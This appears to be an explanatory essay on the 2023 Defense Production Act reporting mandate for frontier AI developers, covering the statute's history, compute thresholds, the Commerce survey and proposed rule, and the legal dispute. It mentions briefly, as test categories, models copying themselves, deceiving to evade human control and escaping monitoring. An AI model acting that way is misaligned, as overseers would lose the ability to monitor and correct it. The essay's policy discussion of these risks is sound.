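# The 2023 Defense Production Act Reporting Mandate as a Signal of State Power over AI Developers

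## The Defense Production Act and what makes a legal power a credible threat

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 US law that lets the president direct, fund and question private industry for national defense. For most of its history, presidents used it for physical goods such as metals, munitions and, later, medical supplies. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Act to require developers of the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government.

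The order was aimed at frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They produce a model through a training run, in which a program processes text and other data and repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations. The largest runs occupy warehouses of specialized chips for weeks or months, so they are expensive and hard to hide. After a run, whoever holds the weights can use the model.

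A developer could read the reporting mandate as paperwork or as a first step toward state control, meaning government power to decide who may develop, release or use a model, with public ownership as the extreme case. Which reading was more reasonable depends partly on the statute and partly on what makes a legal power a credible threat. A threat is credible if its target expects the government to carry it out if the target refuses to comply.

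### Orders, statutes and the Act of 1950

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way, as Donald Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. A statute has to pass both chambers of Congress, and it stays in force until it expires, Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An order can bind private companies only as far as a statute or the Constitution gives the president power over them. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952 when it struck down Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills, which no statute authorized.

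Under the DPA, Congress gives powers to the president, who delegates them to departments by order. In March 2020, Trump gave the health department the Act's power to allocate goods so that it could stop the hoarding of medical equipment. *Defense Production Act* (Spoehr, 2020) defended this step. In September 2026, he let the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to a local news report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). Biden's AI order likewise drew its force from the statute and applied it to a new industry. Trump's cancellation of that order ended the duty to report but left the underlying power available to any later president.

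Congress modeled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, had given Franklin Roosevelt sweeping control of the domestic economy. The original Act had seven titles, four of which Congress let lapse in 1953. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense lists the lapsed powers as those to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. The requisition power, which came closest to nationalization, has not been in the Act since.

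*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, describes the three titles of the Defense Production Act that remain in force. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and prioritize them. It also covers the allocation of goods and services. Title III provides funding through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and other powers, including section 705, which lets the president obtain information from companies. Biden's order relied on section 705.

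The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government used Title I during the Korean War to ration aluminum, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Trump and then Biden used the same title to direct test kits, vaccines and other medical goods where the government wanted them. Much of the Act's recent use, though, has been spending. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion in a single pandemic relief law, according to the Congressional Research Service. When a president invokes the Act, the company involved may well be receiving money, so a developer can learn more about the government's intentions from which title is invoked than from the fact that the Act was used.

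Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" step by step, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020), also by the Congressional Research Service. The definition now covers energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the legal scholar Dan Farber (2026) notes that the law treats renewable energy as a national defense priority, and adds that a truly socialist president would do well to read the Act carefully. Grabow (2026), writing from the free-market side in *The Defense Production Act*, sees the same breadth and complains that a wartime law has become a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention. Under a definition this wide, an AI developer had little assurance that a chatbot fell outside the Act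 merely because it is not a weapon.

### A power with an expiry date

Most of the Act is temporary. At first it needed renewal every year, and Congress trimmed its powers even during the Korean War, as Douglas Bell writes in a history for the Army War College. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, with lapses from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025.

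*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, lists four provisions that do not expire with the rest of the Act, including the review of foreign investments and voluntary agreements with industry. Section 705 and the contract powers of Title I are not among them, so during a lapse the president cannot use the Act to question AI companies or compel them to act.

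A funding law ended the 2025 lapse by reviving the Act until January 30, 2026, and the annual defense bill then extended it to September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, extended it again to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed that bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and it became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The Defense Production Act was therefore in force on October 22, when Trump announced that his administration would use it to put $150 million into gasoline and diesel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

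As of early December 2026, the Act's new expiration date is days away. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the Senate majority leader has begun moving a package that would combine another stopgap funding measure with the annual defense bill. Each of the last three extensions was part of a stopgap or defense bill, so another short one seems likely, though not guaranteed. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Act until September 2031. It would also let the government use its Title I power to put its own orders first only in declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This limit would be weaker than it sounds, because the president can declare a national emergency.

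All this gives a developer some reason to discount threats under the Act, but not much, because waiting for the statute to expire has not worked for most of the past seventy-six years.

### When an act counts as a signal

A government's action toward an industry signals that more control is coming only if a government intent on control is more likely to take that action than one that is not. If both are equally likely to take it, a company learns nothing from it about what will follow, however alarming it looks.

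Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. The numbers that follow are invented. Say a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the government means to take control of frontier AI. It then sees an act that a control-minded government would take with probability 0.8 and any other government with probability 0.5. The new belief is the share of all the ways of reaching this act that run through a control-minded government:

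(0.10 × 0.8) / (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.08 / 0.53 ≈ 15%

The developer should be slightly more worried. But if a control-minded government would take a different act 30% of the time, and any other government only 2% of the time, the same calculation puts the probability that the government is control-minded at 0.03 / 0.048, or about 62%. The table compares these two acts with a third that is rare under either kind of government.

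| Invented act | Probability if bent on control | Probability if not | Ratio | Belief afterwards (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common under both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | about 15% |
| Rare, and much rarer without the aim of control | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 | about 62% |
| Rare under both | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5 | about 14% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio. An act can be unprecedented and still be weak evidence, as in the last row, if a government with modest aims would have been nearly as likely to take it. So the novelty of using a Korean War statute on software companies is not enough by itself to show what the government intended. That also depends on how likely a government that only wanted to learn about dangerous models would have been to do the same.

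If the government never takes the action in the second row, the developer should lower the probability it assigns to a control-minded government, but only from 10% to about 7%, because such a government would usually have held back too.

Evidence from several government acts can add up. Two acts with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would raise the developer's estimate from 10% to about 22% if the acts are independent given the government's aims, but often they are not. Two orders that the same officials draft under the same statute may have one cause, and a developer who counts them as separate evidence will overestimate the threat.

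A government action can also change a company's position without revealing the government's intentions. Rozenshtein observes that Biden's order made it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. That would be true even if nobody in the Biden White House wanted to run an AI company. The next administration inherits the precedent along with the statute.

### Four tests for a legal power

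The American government has many powers it might use against an AI developer, and a developer should fear some much more than others. Four tests help to identify the more serious threats.

The first factor in a threat's credibility is legal authority, meaning whether a statute now in force allows the government to act and whether a court would agree. The answer is often a matter of degree. Under Title I, the government's right to have its orders for an existing product filled first is well established, while its broader power to force new contracts and allocate services is, in Rozenshtein's words, "largely untested". Such doubt weakens a threat but doesn't eliminate it, because a company may have to decide whether to obey before a judge has ruled.

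The second test is reach, meaning whether a lawful power affects the developer's vital interests. These are its weights, its supply of chips, its staff, its money, and its freedom to choose when to release a model, to whom and on what terms. A duty to hand over information affects none of these directly. Even access to every test report a company has written would not let the government stop a training run. Powers over contracts, exports or investment affect the developer more directly, each through a different interest.

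A legal power's credibility also depends on whether the government has the means to enforce it. Officials in 1951 could ration copper because they could measure the supply. To direct an AI developer, they would need people who understand the work well enough to write a sensible order and to notice when a company has obeyed it only on paper. They would also need penalties that hurt a very rich firm. Taking over a laboratory would secure the model weights and the buildings, but the government could not make the researchers stay. A reporting duty therefore matters more than its mild content suggests, because a government would need to know who was training what, and where, before it could use a stronger power.

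The last test is whether the government is willing to accept the consequences of compulsion, which can include a defeat in court, a political fight, slower progress in a technology it wants, and worse relations with companies that the military hopes to buy from. Willingness is also the hardest of the four to judge from outside, and it can change quickly. Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans attacked Biden's reporting duty as overreach. In February 2026, with the text of the statute barely changed, a Republican administration threatened Anthropic with the far stronger powers of Title I.

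Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. A government poses little threat if no official dares to use its sweeping power, or if a determined official has no statute to act under. Signals matter most for the fourth test, willingness, because it has to be inferred from conduct, whereas law, reach and means can mostly be checked in advance. Conduct is better evidence of willingness when it is difficult or risky for the government, since a government with no interest in control has little reason to pick a hard fight over it.

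### Leverage without invocation

A power that passes these tests may never appear in the public record. In a passage Rozenshtein quotes, James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who has studied the DPA, writes that the availability of a possible authority can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation without invoking the law". An official makes a request, and the company reaches an understanding with them because it knows what they could do next. Rozenshtein applies this to the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, arguing that the defense secretary did not need to win in court so long as the threat was credible enough to change behavior.

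A company that cares only about money complies when p × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the government carries out the threat and the action holds up, L is what the company would then lose, and C is the cost of complying. To use invented figures again, a 5% chance of losing $500 million is an expected loss of $25 million, so the company will agree to a request that costs it $20 million and refuse one that costs it $40 million. Shaky legal authority lowers p. With a small p, the government can still win small concessions, but it will not get the company to give up its core product or a principle that its founders and staff hold dear, because C is then very large.

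Baker's point makes the evidence harder to interpret. If these powers work best when nobody invokes them, they may have had an effect even if the government rarely invoked them. A company's cooperation does not prove that effect, because a developer would sign the same agreement whether it was giving in to a quiet request or was glad to help. Distinguishing the two requires some record of what the company wanted before the government asked.

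## What the 2023 order made developers report

The reporting mandate takes up about one page of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the White House (2023) issued on October 30. Most of the order directed federal agencies to write guidelines, studies and plans, but Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from private companies. The part of that section on foreign customers of American cloud companies relied on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act.

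### Who had to report, and on what

The order required two groups to report. The first was companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model, the order's term for a general-purpose AI model with dangerous abilities. A company could therefore have to report before it had trained anything. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, a set of machines connected to work on one task. They had to report only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This group could include a cloud company or a university that had no model of its own.

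Developers had to report much more, and on an ongoing basis. Their reports had to cover any training they were doing or planning, and the physical and digital security protecting it from "sophisticated threats", a phrase broad enough to include foreign intelligence services.

Developers also had to report who owned and who possessed each model's weights, and what they did to protect those weights. These answers would have given officials a list of the people and companies able to run the most capable American models, though the order did not ask for a copy of the weights.

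The last item was the results of red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make a model do harmful or forbidden things. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, 270 days to produce guidance on such tests. Until then, a developer had to hand over the results of any red-team testing it had already done on four dangers:

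- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover flaws in software and write code to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

Developers also had to describe their safety measures. A company that had done no testing had no results to report, so in the first months the duty to report results was heaviest for the companies that tested most. Once NIST had published its guidance, the reports were to cover testing based on it. Even then, the order required developers to report results but did not explicitly require them to run the tests.

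### The definition and the thresholds

The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and is useful in a wide range of contexts. Such a model generally learns through self-supervision, predicting parts of the data without needing people to label examples. It must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

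A model with safeguards could still meet the definition. A chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents counted if it had the underlying knowledge. This makes sense for a security agency, because someone who steals the weights may be able to train the refusals away.

Such a definition is hard to apply before training, when nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. Experts could also disagree about what counts as a serious risk. The order therefore set interim numerical thresholds. They covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 operations if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data center, were networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

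The biological threshold fits the definition badly. A model that works only with DNA or protein sequences is not useful in a wide range of contexts, and it can be far smaller than tens of billions of parameters. The drafters evidently wanted reports on such models anyway, so they set the threshold a thousand times lower than the general one.

The order required Commerce to keep all these numbers up to date, and Commerce could replace them after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. All four have national security duties, which suggests that national security officials would have had a say in which developers the mandate covered.

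### Working the numbers

Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token the model processes, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to show whether a planned model would exceed the reporting threshold.

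Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold, so the developer would not have had to report it. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough to require a report. With 15 trillion tokens, a model would exceed the threshold at about 1.1 trillion parameters.

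Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula, so two models with the same total number of parameters can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

The order's cluster threshold covered sites that could train roughly one reportable model a month. At 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% use, the run would take about 29 days. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so a cluster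 at the threshold would need around 100,000 of them.

The cluster threshold was of little use for biological models, because many organizations could have trained a reportable model without a reportable cluster. The same site at 40% use would pass 10^23 operations in about 42 minutes, and one with a hundredth of its capacity would need less than three days.

### One survey and a proposed rule

The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs industrial surveys and export controls. BIS had already set out the procedures it needed in *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015), a rule for compulsory surveys of industries that support national defense. Such surveys usually cover employment, supply chains, finances and research.

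On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later called this a "pilot survey" in the press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

It is unclear how many companies answered. BIS gave no figure in the press release or in the rule it proposed that September, although it wrote in the proposed rule that it had collected information through the survey. The best clue is its estimate, also in the proposed rule, that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Oddly, the range still included zero more than seven months after a compulsory survey. BIS may have kept it vague to protect confidential answers, or the survey may not have settled the question.

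The Federal Register (2024) published the proposed rule on September 11. The rule would have turned the single survey into a quarterly requirement. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover any such plans until October 15.

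BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything BIS did not understand, though it could ask for more time to clarify. If the company stopped doing reportable work, it would still have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, so a single large training run would keep it in contact with BIS for nearly two years.

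The proposal kept the main threshold for models but changed several of the others.

| Threshold | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
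| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | One data center | No such condition |

Sparsity is a shortcut that lets a chip skip some calculations involving zeros. Chipmakers often advertise the higher speed it allows, which is about double for the H100. The order left it unclear which speed to use, so the threshold for a reportable cluster could have been either 50,000 or 100,000 of those chips. The proposal used the lower speed, which put the threshold at 100,000. It also narrowed the reporting duty by requiring a faster network, but widened it by dropping the single-site condition, so that the duty covered machines working together across several buildings or cities.

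BIS also made the questions more open-ended. They had to address the order's three topics but "may not be limited to" them. BIS added a fourth topic, covering other information about the safety and reliability of models and any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The rule's introduction listed this topic among the requirements of section 4.2, but the order contains only the first three. The fourth topic meant that a developer could not know in advance what BIS would ask.

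The paperwork would have taken little time. BIS estimated it at 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents combined. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of work for one employee.

BIS's reasons for the rule deserve more attention from a developer than the cost. BIS wrote that the government "must be ready to take actions" that would make American dual-use foundation models available to the defense industry. The actions it mentioned included stimulating model development, investing in the defense industry and ensuring that safeguards against theft or misuse were in place. The government needed to know how many companies were building such models, how reliable and secure the models were, and what an adversary could do with similar ones.

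The Act authorizes studies of how well American industry can support national defense, so BIS had to connect its questions to defense supply whatever the White House wanted. A government that only wanted warning of dangerous models would have written much the same paragraphs, so they are weak evidence of a plan to tell companies what to build and for whom.

### Penalties and confidentiality

Biden's order used Section 705 to require written reports, but the section gives the president much broader powers. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. A later administration could send inspectors to a data center or question an executive under oath if this were necessary or appropriate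 to enforce or administer the Act.

A willful failure to comply can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to the text on LegalFix, a legal reference site. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Prison is a more serious risk for an executive who decides to ignore the survey, although the government would first have to win a conviction and prove that the failure was willful. Even with such mild penalties, a company had little to gain from defying a request that took a few hundred hours of work to answer.

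Section 705 also bars officials from publishing or disclosing companies' confidential information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defense. According to FindLaw's copy of the provision, an official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine, a year in prison, or both. BIS also promises, on a page about its compulsory surveys, that an organization's answers will not affect its eligibility for government funding. These rules protect companies well against leaks to competitors, but less well against the government itself, which could use the information in deciding what to do next.

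The government's power to collect information under section 705 may also outlast the rest of the Act. Section 705 is not one of the permanent provisions, but the U.S. Code grants the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company that refused to answer during a lapse would need a court to disregard those words. If Congress misses the December 11, 2026 deadline, the government's power to compel contracts will be in more doubt than its power to collect information.

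### Cancellation

Public comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the Commerce Department's regulations, but in July 2026 that part still ended at section 702.6, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules. The quarterly reports never began, and the only collection of information BIS has described is the January 2024 survey.

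BIS could still write new questions for AI developers without another presidential order on AI. President Barack Obama delegated the survey power to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and BIS's general survey regulations remain in effect.

### What the mandate did not do

The mandate did not require approval or block any release. A developer could train a model of any size, find that it helped amateurs make a biological weapon, report this to BIS and put the model on sale the next day without breaking section 4.2. The six-month notice in the proposed rule had no waiting period, so a company could start training before BIS had sent its questions. Developers could also set their own prices, choose their customers and decide how much testing was enough.

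In its press release on the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the reported information would be vital to ensuring that AI technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the rule contained no such standards and no test that a model could fail. A cautious developer might have taken the phrase as a hint that standards would follow. But in the same release, the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, presented the reports as a continuation of its long history of defense industry surveys.

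The mandate's lack of approval power reflects the law Biden chose more than how much control he wanted. Section 705 is a power to obtain information, so a president who wanted to license AI models would have had to find another statute or ask Congress for one.

The order required companies to report where their computing clusters were, who possessed their model weights, and how they protected those weights. A government planning to take control of the industry would want to know the first two. So would a government that feared China might steal the weights, and it would also ask how companies protected them. Because both aims would require nearly the same information, the list should have changed a developer's estimate of the government's intentions only a little.

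### A compute threshold three years later

When BIS proposed its rule, it noted that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the threshold of 10^26 operations. The mandate was meant to cover the next generation of models, and training runs were growing quickly.

Developers have since found ways to build much better models without crossing the order's threshold of 10^26 training operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post on how AI companies might agree to slow their progress. Citing the post, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than the threshold, including some that set new performance records.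 Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from each operation.

In a forum discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter points out that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, to have used more. According to the discussion's opening post, Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This strengthens the finding, because developers now use a good deal of computing power on reinforcement learning, and leaving it out would have made the models look smaller than they were.

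If the 2023 threshold still applied, most of the Claude models of 2026 would not have triggered a report by themselves. A fixed threshold can go out of date quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year. A model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth as much, and its developer could build it without reporting it.

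Anthropic might well still have had to file reports. Under the proposed rule, one model above the 10^26-operation threshold would have been enough for BIS to start asking questions. The rule defined a dual-use foundation model by what it could do, without mentioning that threshold, so BIS might have tried to ask about smaller models too. Anthropic could have objected that BIS had said the reports were meant for models that met its technical thresholds.

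The cluster threshold has remained more useful, because a developer with many medium-sized training runs still needs a great deal of hardware. At 40% use, a cluster at the threshold can finish a run of 10^25 operations in about three days. But the reporting duty applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed the cluster. If a developer rented its computing power, the cloud company might report instead, and the government would learn where the machines were but not what they were used to train.

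Commerce could have lowered the threshold for models, since the order told it to revise the numbers as needed. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, but also many less capable models built with older methods. BIS would then have had to question more companies to find the few models that mattered. The lower threshold would eventually have gone out of date too.

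The alternative is to measure what models can do. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic proposes testing a finished model's abilities, testing whether it can escape monitoring, and measuring how much AI contributes to building new AI systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These measures are closer to the order's definition of a dangerous model than the threshold of 10^26 operations was, but they are harder to administer. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, while most tests of ability require a model to test, and the results need expert judgment. A government that revived the mandate on this basis would need more skilled staff and much closer access to the companies than BIS asked for in 2024.

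## The dispute over whether the reporting mandate was lawful

Biden could impose the reporting mandate on private companies only if Congress had given him the power. His order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole without naming a section, so lawyers had to work out which part he was relying on. *The AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, set out the Act's definition of national defense and left open whether the disclosures fell within it. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a study for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded that the main basis was section 705, because the order closely followed its wording. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this two months later in its proposed rule.

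### What section 705 permits

Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and the last two words are broad enough to cover a questionnaire. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. That discretion is wide, but the information still has to serve the Act's purposes. Much of the dispute was about how close that connection must be.

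In 2003, Congress added that the power "includes" gathering information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense. That word suggests that such studies are one permitted use among several. Critics rarely mentioned a limit in the same subsection of the U.S. Code. The president must issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they start it, and that no federal agency already has adequate data.

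If someone refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 lets the president seek an injunction against anyone who violates the Act. A company that defied the survey might therefore have faced a civil case as well as the criminal penalties.

### The usual surveys

The Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for "industrial base assessments", one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense. BIS conducts them at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and other agencies. Bullock and colleagues mention a 2018 study of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft and a 2022 study of information and communications technology. They also found that Commerce had assessed the American AI sector in August 1994. Commerce therefore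 considered AI a proper subject for such a study 29 years before Biden's order, but the 1994 assessment does not show whether the department could demand safety results every quarter.

Few people seem to have known this history. At a House Oversight Committee hearing in March 2024, transcribed in *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said he was not aware of any such use. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, said he knew of no case before Biden's order.

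Yet Chilson described the industrial base assessments in his written testimony for the same hearing, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wrote that they help the government decide where to pay for new capacity under Title III, so he may have left them out of his answer because he saw them as a step toward production.

### Production and safety

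Republican officials objected that the Act is meant to increase production. In February 2024, Utah's attorney general, Sean Reyes, led 20 states in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. According to a statement from Reyes's office, the states argued that the president may order the production of materials for military defense but may not supervise the development of a new technology. Chilson told Congress that the mandate would mainly produce "reams of filings" and a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy on their own.

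This is a fair description of Titles I and III, but section 705 belongs to Title VII, which has other purposes. For example, Title VII lets the president block foreign investments, a power that restricts companies without producing anything. The states' letter also wrongly called the mandate a "gatekeeping" scheme with mandatory testing. The order did not explicitly require tests or block any release.

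Production still matters to the legal question because the information has to help the president administer an Act meant to secure defense supplies. Chilson argued that the Act addresses one risk, that American industry might fail to supply what defense and disaster recovery require. Nobody feared a shortage of AI, and if anything the White House seemed worried about too much of it. On this view, a company's safety tests fell outside the Act's scope.

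BIS answered in the Federal Register that defense manufacturers already used AI in aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and that they could not safely build a model into a weapon without knowing how reliable it was and whether an enemy could manipulate it. Bullock and colleagues similarly argue that safety testing is as much a part of advanced manufacturing as injection molding. They note that the C-17 study has more than ten pages on what suppliers paid for physical and cyber security. The comparison is helpful, but it is imperfect because the C-17 is a military aircraft, while BIS wanted test results for commercial models that the military might never buy.

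The most detailed case against the mandate came from Mehra (2025), a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. In *Executive Orders on AI*, she argued that a court would look for a "nexus", or clear connection, between the order and the Act's core purposes. She took this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Bill Clinton had issued under another broadly worded statute. Under this test, a president must show more than that an order might do some good. Mehra thought Biden's order failed because it rested on vague concerns about ethics, bias and jobs.

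However, some of her evidence comes from other parts of the order. The warning she quotes about fraud, discrimination and displaced workers is in section 1, the introduction. Section 4.2 covered test results about dangers such as biological weapons and hacking, which are much closer to national defense.

Mehra also accepts that a president could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would also let the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which goes well beyond anything Biden demanded. She therefore objects largely to Biden's reasons, and a president could answer much of her objection by drafting the order differently. BIS gave reasons closer to the ones she wanted, but only in September 2024, more than seven months after it sent out the survey.

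### Whether the president needed an emergency

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the March hearing, added that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the new powers had no natural end. The argument sounds strong because the public mostly hears about the Act during wars and disasters.

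But this is the weakest of the objections. As Bullock and colleagues point out, section 705 doesn't require an emergency. At most, the information may have to be relevant to national defense, and the government had already put "next-generation AI" and "safe and/or secure AI" on its list of technologies that could matter to national security. Mehra herself quotes Congress as saying the Act was meant to meet defense needs in peacetime as well as in emergencies.

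A better authority for the critics was President George H. W. Bush. When he signed amendments to the Act in 1992, he objected that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who owned and worked in businesses. But his statement is not binding, and Congress evidently disagreed with him. The 1992 amendments raised the maximum fine under section 705 from $1,000 to $10,000, and in 2003 Congress wrote industry studies into the text.

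### A survey without an end

The critics had a stronger case against the order's demand for reports "on an ongoing basis". Bullock and colleagues call the main public arguments against the mandate "legally dubious" but concede that this part was unusual. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas Biden's order set up something closer to permanent monitoring.

The wording of section 705 does not rule out ongoing reporting. It allows the president to require "reports and the keeping of such records", and keeping records is a continuing task. BIS argued that AI was advancing so quickly that the government needed an "ongoing assessment" to have accurate information.

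BIS would have had more trouble meeting the duty to define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance. Its proposed rule left the list of topics open, so a company could reasonably have argued that the inquiry had no defined scope. BIS could have replied that it would define the scope each time it sent questions.

The mandate also had a procedural weakness. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a request for information that lacks a valid approval number. BIS planned to collect the quarterly reports under its existing approval for industry surveys. A company might have argued that this approval did not cover a permanent reporting system.

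These arguments would have been stronger against the quarterly rule than against the January 2024 survey, which looked much more like BIS's usual work. The strongest objections therefore applied to a rule that BIS never finalized.

### Large powers in old statutes

The Supreme Court has grown suspicious of governments that claim large new powers under old laws. Under its major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to conclude that Congress granted a power of great economic or political significance unless it did so clearly. Mehra, citing *West Virginia v. EPA*, thought a court might apply the doctrine to the mandate. She pointed to the cost of preparing disclosures, the risk of delayed products and the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024.

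She had no dollar figure for the cost, but it appears to have been small. BIS expected its quarterly reporting rule to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. At an illustrative rate of $300 an hour, that would cost $1.5 million, while Mehra puts the AI market's revenue in the year after the order at more than $214 billion. Delays could have cost much more, but the mandate did not require companies to wait before releasing a model. Section 705 also explicitly mentions reports, records and inspections, so the government did not have to infer the power from vague language.

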